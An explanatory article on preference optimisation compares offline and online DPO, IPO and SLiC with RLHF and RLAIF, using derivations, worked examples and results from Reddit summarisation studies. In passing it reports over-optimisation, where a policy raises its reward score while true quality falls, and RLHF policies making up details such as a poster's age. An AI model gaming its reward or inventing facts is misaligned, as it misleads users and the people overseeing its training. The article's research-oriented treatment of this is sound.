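# Online and offline preference optimisation compared with RLHF and RLAIF

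## What separates online, offline, RLHF and RLAIF methods?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the one chosen. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text and imitate good examples, partly because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has offline and online forms. RLHF and RLAIF are named after the source of the judgements, DPO is named after the algorithm, and "online" and "offline" usually refer to when the responses are generated, so two methods with different names may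 differ in one respect or several.

### From a comparison to an objective

Much of the evidence comes from summarisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to shorten Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day, at the beach, and asks for tips. Summary A begins "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" and includes a question about what to bring and do. Summary B begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach" and keeps the poster's nerves and his request for tips. Suppose a reader prefers B because A leaves out that this is a first date. The two summaries, with a label marking B as better, form a preference pair.

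The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The policy gives some probability to A, some to B, and the rest to every other text it could write about the beach date, and preference training changes how the probability is divided among them.

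Preference optimisation rarely starts from a raw model. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to reproduce example responses, in this case the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. The policy starts as a copy of the resulting SFT baseline. A second, frozen copy usually serves as the reference model, which the trainer uses to measure how far the policy has drifted.

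People disagree about summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of the comparisons they checked, so a theory of preferences has to deal in probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

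$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, readers are equally likely to pick A or B. If B's reward is higher by 1, they pick B about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. The formula also cannot represent circular preferences, in which readers mostly favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

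The trainer estimates the hidden reward with a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT baseline with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. For each preference pair, with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind. After training, the reward model can score summaries that no person has read. The reward model is fixed if the trainer does not retrain it while the policy learns.

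RLHF, RLAIF and DPO can all start from the same objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy itself writes to prompts from a dataset $D$. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model. The drift is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy concentrates on text that is unlikely under the reference model. If the policy has become four times as likely as the reference model to write B,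 B's log-ratio is about 1.4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.14.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. If the penalty is too weak, the policy over-optimises, meaning that further training raises the reward score while true quality falls. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, observed this in both online and offline training, with quality first rising and then falling as KL divergence grew. They therefore compare the quality each method achieves at the same KL divergence.

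Such studies usually measure quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. The judge, which can be a person or a model, evaluates finished systems and has no part in training them.

### How the methods multiplied

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players using a reward model fitted to people's choices between short video clips. They collected these choices while the policy was still learning. When they collected them all at the start instead, the results were poor: on Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to GPT-2, and Stiennon and colleagues extended the work on summarisation to larger models a year later. *Constitutional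 AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) used harmlessness labels from a model that chose which response better fitted a written principle, and called the method RLAIF. DPO followed in May 2023. It trains the policy on preference pairs with a classification loss and needs no separate reward model. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that a similar method, SLiC, came out slightly earlier but did not catch on, while DPO or its variants were used in many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct. SLiC, DPO and a further variant, IPO, are direct alignment methods that began offline, but researchers soon tried to give them fresh data. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed training DPO in rounds, and *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used an AI model to compare new responses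 at every training step.

### Three choices behind the labels

Suppose that, after some training, the policy answers the beach post with a summary, C, that did not exist when training began. The methods differ in what happens to C.

In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of labelled response pairs and writes no new responses. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes the pairs, but they add that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from other models. In online training, the policy learns from responses it writes during training, one per prompt or, for DPO, two to compare. Tang and colleagues isolate the effect of this choice by keeping the loss the same and changing only the source of the responses. For either source, the data's coverage is the extent to which the responses resemble what the best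 possible policy would write.

The trainer must also choose whether people compare the responses, as in RLHF, or an AI model does, as in RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formulates RLAIF by replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI model does. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two by training one reward model on human labels and another on labels from a large model, PaLM 2 L, then using the same reinforcement learning with each. Bai and colleagues' RLAIF was partly RLHF, because their reward model learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

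The usual names don't indicate the remaining choice, which is whether the people or AI model providing the preferences ever see C. In the common form of RLHF, people compare A and B but never see C. A reward model learns from their comparisons, then scores C as soon as the policy writes it, and can do so as often as training requires. It therefore scores new samples using old human feedback. Bai and colleagues write that RLHF's reward signal comes from a model "rather than from immediate human oversight". RLAIF with a fixed reward model has the same structure, with an AI labeller in place of the people.

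Tang and colleagues point out that the reward model in online training learns from the same preference pairs that an offline method such as DPO uses directly. If the online method does better, the gain therefore cannot come from additional human judgements.

A fixed reward model also becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale" once the policy's responses no longer resemble those it learned from. One remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model, which Ziegler and colleagues found worthwhile for summarisation in 2019. Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes weekly updates as typical. The other remedy is to have an AI model assess C directly. Guo and colleagues prompt an AI annotator to choose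 between C and D, then use DPO to update the policy on that choice. In direct-RLAIF, which Lee and colleagues introduced, the AI model rates C from 1 to 10 and the rating becomes the reward. People could in principle make these judgements during training, but they would have to make a great many. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps, or some 256,000 samples, to change a model's behaviour visibly.

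### Online is not quite the same as on-policy

Training is online if new responses from the policy, and judgements on them, keep arriving while it runs. It is on-policy if the responses come from the current policy, meaning the model with exactly the parameters it has at that update. The two usually go together, and many authors use the terms interchangeably, but online training can also use off-policy data. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that generate responses and update the policy in parallel to save time. By the time a response is used in an update, the policy has changed, by as many as 128 steps in the paper's experiments, so the training is online but the data is off-policy. The online setting in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) is another mixed case, since each pair holds one response from the current policy and one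 from some other model.

A stored dataset cannot stay on-policy for long. Even if the SFT baseline generated every response in it, the first update changes the policy, so the responses no longer come from the current policy.

Preference optimisation methods fall on a continuum between training on a fixed dataset and constantly sampling new responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a copy of the policy writes the responses, and the trainer refreshes the copy every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and semi-online when $s$ is larger. Iterative DPO, which trains in rounds, refreshes even less often. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, the model trains on the original pairs, then writes four responses to each new prompt. A reward model scores them, the best and worst become a new pair, and a second round of training uses the old and new pairs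 together. Guo and colleagues and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classify iterative DPO as on-policy, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because the second round trains on responses written by the first round's model.

The table sets out the main methods by these choices, with direct-RLAIF and relabelled RLHF added for contrast.

| Method | Responses the policy learns from | Source of the judgement | Do the people or AI model behind the preferences assess the current policy's responses? |
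|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Stored pairs | People or an AI model, before training | No |
| Iterative DPO | Stored pairs, plus new ones from the previous round's model | Reward model for the new pairs | No |
| Online DPO with a fixed reward model | Current policy | Reward model fitted to earlier human or AI preferences | No |
| Online DPO with an AI annotator | Current policy | AI model choosing between two responses | Yes |
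| RLHF with a fixed reward model | Current policy | Reward model fitted to earlier human preferences | No |
| RLAIF with a fixed reward model | Current policy | Reward model fitted to earlier AI preferences | No |
| RLHF with repeated relabelling | Current policy | Reward model retrained on new human preferences | Yes, at intervals |
| Direct-RLAIF | Current policy | AI model rating single responses | Yes |

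The last column groups standard RLHF with offline DPO, although the second column separates them. Standard RLHF and online DPO with an AI annotator differ in the algorithm, the source of the preferences and the freshness of the judgement, so a comparison between the two cannot by itself show which of these caused a difference in results.

In older papers, "online" often refers to how the labels were collected. Ziegler and colleagues called their training online when they kept collecting human labels as the policy improved, and offline when all the labels were for the original model's responses. In both cases, the policy learned from its own fresh samples. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had moved to the offline setting, meaning that they sent labellers large batches and retrained on all the labels collected so far, even though the batches included summaries from the current policy.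 *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses "Online-RLHF" for repeated relabelling and retraining. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* cites OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction-following, a standard case of RLHF, as an example of the offline setting. Guo and colleagues, however, count the reinforcement learning step of RLHF as online.

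## How does each method turn a preference into a model update?

Each of these methods updates the model by changing a response's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the log-probability of each response the policy has just generated, according to that response's score. Direct alignment methods train on pairs of responses and need only a label showing which one was preferred.

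### Reinforcement learning with a reward model

In RLHF, the trainer fits the reward model to the preference pairs, freezes it, and then repeats this loop:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The trainer subtracts the KL penalty, which leaves $R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.
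4. The trainer estimates how much better or worse than expected each response, or each token in it, turned out to be. This difference is the advantage.
5. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Reinforcement learning can train on prompts that have no preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a reinforcement learning baseline that also trained on Reddit posts for which nobody had compared summaries, and DPO could not use those posts.

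The trainer cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to $\theta$, because the policy draws discrete tokens before the reward model scores anything. A tiny change in $\theta$ alters the chance of writing "cycling" but leaves the word itself the same. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

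The right-hand side can be estimated from just samples, their scores and the gradients of their log-probabilities. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. If two summaries score 10.2 and 9.8, the update pushes both up with almost equal force, and the small difference emerges only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 10 turns the scores into +0.2 and −0.2. The average gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so a push applied equally to all of them cancels out.

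In the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the baseline comes from a value function. This is a second trained network, which reads the prompt and the tokens written so far and predicts the penalised reward still to come. The advantage of token $t$ is then

$$A_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

where $r_t$ is that token's share of the KL penalty, plus the reward model's score if the token is the last. Suppose the value function predicts 0.6 after "Going on my first ever date" and 0.7 after "tomorrow". If the penalty on that token is zero, "tomorrow" has an advantage of 0.1. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes, the reward model is therefore used to train two networks, the policy and the value function (2025). The second is hard to train well. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, point out that judging a summary from its first few words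 would be very difficult even for a person, and they suspect that errors in these estimates add noise. Rafailov and colleagues mention a cheaper baseline from earlier work, the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt.

PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises

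$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token starts at probability 0.30 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.36 does not increase the objective further. If its advantage is negative, lowering its probability below 0.24 does not increase the objective further. This limit allows the trainer to make several updates on one batch before sampling new responses from the policy.

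Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with the value function. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score is the baseline:

$$A(y^i) = r(x, y^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y^j)$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it has no value function to estimate which tokens helped. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the reward into a separate term of the loss. If all the responses in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the scores provide no signal for that prompt. PPO's correction for slightly old samples has been proved unbiased, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that the proof relies on advantages for single tokens, so it does not carry over to GRPO.

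RLAIF uses the same loop as RLHF but fits the reward model to an AI model's choices. Direct-RLAIF skips the fitting and uses the AI model's rating as the reward $r(x,y)$.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

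This takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$, the partition function, so that the results sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

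$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

On its own this is of little practical use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives

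$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. DPO does fit a reward model, but the reward model and the policy are the same network, which Lambert says people often misunderstand. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality, because adding a constant for each prompt can put any reward function in this form without changing preferences.

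The trainer takes a stored pair of responses, computes the log-probability of each under the policy and the reference model, and updates the policy by gradient descent to lower the loss. If the model that generated the responses isn't available to serve as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a substitute on the preferred responses.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that some finite set of rewards fits them best. This result assumes complete knowledge of the preferences, so the two methods may still produce different policies when trained on a limited dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* also notes that lowering the DPO loss does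 not guarantee any particular increase in expected reward.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose that partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the two summaries of the beach post have these log-probabilities:

| Summary | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | −40 | −41 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Loser | −45 | −43 | −2 | −0.2 |

A log-probability of −40 is normal for a short text. For a 30-token summary, it corresponds to a probability of about 0.26 per token.

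The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.3, so the policy's implied probability that a reader would pick the winner is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$. The loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. Before training, when the policy matched the reference model, the margin was zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

The gradient of the loss shows what the update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1 - 0.574)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

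Gradient descent raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, each with weight $0.1 \times 0.426 \approx 0.043$. If the policy favoured the loser by the same margin, the weight would be 0.057, so misordered pairs get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The loss still depends only on the margin. If the log-probabilities fell to −42 and −48, the margin would rise to 0.4 and the loss would drop to 0.513, even though both summaries had become less likely. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO.

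Now suppose the policy has just written both summaries itself, and a reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The KL penalty takes 0.1 from the winner, leaving 1.1. The loser has become less likely than it was under the reference model, so its penalty is negative and its reward rises to 0.6. The average is 0.85, which makes the advantages +0.25 and −0.25. A policy-gradient update would raise the winner's log-probability and lower the loser's, as DPO does. (This calculation subtracts the penalty from the reward, as in RLHF with PPO, and uses the group average of GRPO as the baseline. With the penalty in the loss, as GRPO has it, the advantages would be +0.4 and −0.4 and the penalty would act separately.)

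The penalised rewards differ by 0.5, which is the reward model's gap of 0.8 minus the DPO margin of 0.3. As the margin grows towards 0.8, the advantages shrink to zero and the policy-gradient update stops separating the two summaries. DPO uses a label rather than scores, so its update doesn't stop there. At a margin of 0.8, the policy's implied probability that the winner is preferred would be 69%, and DPO would still increase the margin with a weight of 0.031. In a large dataset, disagreement between readers about similar pairs limits the margin. If there is only one label, or all the labels agree, the loss sets no limit.

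### What IPO and SLiC change

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in response to this problem. They consider a case with two possible responses, in which the reference model gives each a 50% chance and readers always prefer the first. DPO's optimum then gives the first response all the probability, however large $\beta$ is. Small datasets can make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. If 80% of readers would prefer one response but the dataset has a single comparison, the data will probably show a unanimous preference for that response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less exposed in practice because its separately trained reward model underfits. The reward model does not reach the infinite rewards needed to fit unanimous labels exactly, so the KL penalty still keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

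IPO replaces the reward with something bounded. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as the usual RLHF objective in which a response's reward is its chance of beating a response drawn from the reference model. That chance can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains. If $h$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the loss is

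$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

In the worked pair, the gap between the two log-ratios is $h = 1 - (-2) = 3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 and the loss is 4, so the update widens the gap until it reaches 5. With $\beta = 1$, the value Guo and colleagues use for IPO, the target is 0.5. The gap is already larger than that, so the update would narrow it. In the example with two responses, IPO gives the preferred one 62% of the probability at $\beta = 1$ and over 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

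Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained tiny policies to choose among three responses, using a dataset in which the first was preferred to the other two and the second to the third. DPO moved all the probability to the first response at every value of $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when $\beta$ was large. These toy problems involve no language model, but they isolate the difference between the losses.

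IPO's fixed target can leave the policy favouring the losing response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens even when the policy fits the IPO loss perfectly, if the reference model favours the losing response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, that threshold is 5.

SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, uses a hinge: it pushes with constant force until the winner is far enough ahead, then stops. The version that Zhao and colleagues applied to human preferences is

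$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x)$$

It compares the policy's own log-probabilities and needs no reference model. The second term limits drift by continuing to train on a target text, which can be the example summary from supervised fine-tuning. With the paper's margin of $\delta = 1$, the first term is zero for the worked pair, because the winner's log-probability is already 5 higher than the loser's.

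Zhao and colleagues took pairs from two sources, the stored human comparisons and new summaries written by the SFT baseline. The baseline wrote eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on the same human comparisons compared them in a knockout tournament. The ranking model read two summaries together and agreed with people on 73.2% of held-out pairs, against 71.3% for a reward model that scored summaries one at a time. The researchers attribute the difference to noise from turning comparisons into single scores, which reinforcement learning normally requires.

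Later papers usually use the name SLiC for a different loss. Guo and colleagues use $\max(0, 1 - \beta h)$, which includes the reference model again and amounts to DPO with a hinge in place of the logistic curve. With $\beta = 0.1$, the worked pair has a loss of 0.7, and it would stop contributing to the update once its gap reached 10. They set $\beta$ to 0.002 for this loss, which raises that threshold to 500, a gap that short summaries rarely if ever reach.

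### Online AI feedback

None of these losses depends on who wrote the responses or when. Guo and colleagues exploit this by leaving the loss alone and replacing the stored pair with a new one at every step:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Ask the AI annotator which is better, once in each order, and average the two results.
4. Label the response with the higher average as the winner and the other as the loser.
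5. Update the policy with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss on that pair, and return to the first step.

The annotator's prompt describes what makes a good summary, gives the post and both candidates, and ends where the answer should go. Instead of having the annotator write out a verdict, the trainer reads the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" at that point and converts them into two probabilities that sum to one. The trainer does this with the candidates in both orders and averages the results, because language models tend to favour a response for its position. Suppose the annotator gives summary C a 70% chance when C comes first and 40% when it comes second. The two orders produce different winners, and the average of 55% narrowly favours C.

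Making the loss online raises a mathematical question. In offline DPO, $\theta$ appears only in the loss. In online DPO, it also determines which responses the policy samples, and through them which one the annotator picks. The full gradient of the expected loss $\ell$ would therefore have two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

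Guo and colleagues keep only the first part. They place a "stop-gradient" on the sampling and annotation, so that the trainer treats the labelled pair as if it had come from a file. This is partly for convenience, since drawing tokens and choosing a winner aren't smooth operations that a gradient could pass through. The second part would also train the policy towards the wrong goal, because it makes pairs with a low loss more likely, and a pair has a low loss when the policy already ranks it as the annotator does, however poor both responses are. RLHF can't drop the effect of $\theta$ on sampling, because the reward affects the policy only through the responses the policy samples. It uses the policy-gradient identity to estimate that effect. There too, no gradient passes through the reward model, whose score only multiplies the gradient of a log-probability.

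*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same stop-gradient but keeps the strength of the preference. A trained preference model gives the first response a probability $p$ of being better. The method computes the loss with each response in turn as the winner, then weights the two results by $p$ and $1-p$. With $p = 0.7$, the worked pair's DPO loss becomes $0.7 \times 0.554 + 0.3 \times 0.854 = 0.644$. The weight on the update falls from $0.1 \times 0.426$ to $0.1 \times (0.7 - 0.574)$ and reaches zero once the policy also implies a probability of 0.7, a stopping point that DPO lacks when the label only names a winner and a loser.

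Training online can change which policy a loss favours. Offline IPO trains a policy to beat a fixed set of responses. Online IPO trains it to beat its own responses, and training settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no other policy could do better against it once the KL penalty is counted. DPO is less affected. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, online DPO can still settle at the RLHF optimum.

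### Memory and computation

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, in RLHF or RLAIF | Policy and value function | Reward model, reference model | Write a response per prompt, score it, estimate values, update both networks |
| GRPO | Policy | Reward model, reference model | Write a group of responses per prompt, score each, update the policy |
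| Offline DPO or IPO | Policy | Reference model, or its stored log-probabilities | Read two stored responses, update the policy |
| SLiC as Zhao and colleagues used it | Policy | None | Read two stored responses and a target text, update the policy |
| Online DPO with an AI annotator | Policy | Reference model, annotator | Write two responses per prompt, query the annotator in both orders, update the policy |

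Zhao and colleagues estimate that Stiennon and colleagues' PPO set-up, which has four networks of equal size, needs four times as much memory for model weights as SLiC. Offline DPO needs an amount in between if the reference model stays loaded. But since the stored responses never change, the trainer can run the reference model over the whole dataset once, save the log-probabilities and unload it, which Lambert says halves peak memory. Online DPO can't do this because the reference model has to process new responses at each step. The annotator may also be much larger than the policy. Guo and colleagues mostly trained the smallest version of PaLM 2 with the largest as annotator, and at their batch size of 128 each step required 256 new responses and 256 annotator queries.

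Generating responses is slow because the policy produces them one token at a time, whereas it can process a stored response in a single pass. SLiC with the ranking model needs roughly a million generated summaries, about as many as PPO did, but they all come from the frozen SFT baseline, so any number of machines can generate them in parallel before training starts. In PPO, the policy changes after each batch (512 summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' case), so the next batch has to wait for the update. Online systems often run generation on separate hardware. The experiments in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating responses, or 16 for a run that combined mathematics with general instructions.

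## Which method wins on summarisation?

Online DPO takes more compute per step than offline DPO, so it is only worth using if it produces a better model. Researchers have often compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts. In a widely used comparison from 2024, human raters strongly preferred summaries from online DPO to those from offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF. But that experiment changed both who labelled the responses and where the responses came from, and newer studies reproduce only part of its ranking.

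### The TL;DR task

"TL;DR" is short for "too long; didn't read". Reddit users put it before a brief summary of their own post, which gives researchers long texts already paired with summaries. Völske and colleagues published a large set of such posts in 2017.

Ziegler and colleagues used the posts for preference training two years later. Labellers preferred the policy trained with a reward model that was retrained on new labels 71% of the time over the policy trained with a fixed reward model, which often wrote inaccurate summaries. On the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, a fixed reward model worked about as well.

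Stiennon and colleagues then filtered the posts for quality and added the human comparisons that later studies rely on. Lee and colleagues count about 123,000 posts and 92,000 comparisons in the version they used. The original paper reports fewer comparisons.

The task became a standard test largely because the data covers every stage of training. The posts serve as prompts, the users' summaries as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the human comparisons as training data for either a reward model or offline DPO. Summaries are also short, so sampling them takes little compute and a rater can quickly check one against the post. The criteria for a good summary are also fairly concrete: coherence, accuracy and coverage of the important points.

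*Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses a common setup. It fine-tunes on Völske and colleagues' data, does preference training on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, and then has GPT-4o compare the model's summaries of 500 posts with those the Reddit users wrote. Other studies compare the model with its own SFT baseline instead, so the same win rate may mean different things in different papers.

### Human labels against AI labels

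To compare RLHF and RLAIF, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 XS, the smallest Google model in the study, on Reddit summaries and used it as the initial policy. Both reward models were the same size as the policy. The AI labeller was the much larger PaLM 2 L. It relabelled the pairs that people had compared, generating reasoning about the two summaries before giving a preference.

The reinforcement learning step used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, with a value function as the baseline. For each post, three human evaluators then ranked the summaries from the different policies, without ties.

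The evaluators preferred RLAIF to the SFT baseline 71% of the time and RLHF 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they compared RLAIF directly with RLHF, they preferred each half the time. They preferred both methods to the Reddit users' own summaries more often than to the SFT baseline, 79% of the time for RLAIF and 80% for RLHF.

This equality is a little surprising, because the reward models were not equally accurate. On held-out human comparisons, the one trained on human labels picked the preferred summary 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to its usefulness in training. The accuracy test also favours the model trained on human labels, since its training labels come from the same source as the test labels.

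The researchers read the summaries to find differences that a win rate would hide. The two policies often wrote similar summaries, but RLHF sometimes made up plausible details, such as an age of 20 for a poster who had not given one, and RLAIF sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When annotators ranked 70 pairs without knowing which policy wrote which summary, the differences in accuracy, coverage and coherence were not significant. Training a reward model on both human and AI labels did not improve on RLHF alone. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for RLHF in the same test.

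The results for helpfulness in dialogue were similar. RLAIF beat the baseline 63% of the time, and RLHF beat it 64% of the time. On harmlessness, evaluators judged each response separately and found 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the baseline's. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, so RLAIF produced summaries of about the same quality as RLHF's for much less money.

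### Adding online and offline DPO

Guo and colleagues added DPO to this comparison. They again used PaLM 2 XS as the policy and followed Lee and colleagues' procedures for RLHF and RLAIF. Offline DPO and RLHF used preferences from the stored human comparisons, while online DPO and RLAIF used preferences from PaLM 2 L.

Three human raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 and picked the best of the four. They chose online DPO's summary in 58% of cases, offline DPO's in 7%, RLHF's in 6% and RLAIF's in 3%, with ties in the remaining 26%. Excluding ties, they chose online DPO's summary 78% of the time.

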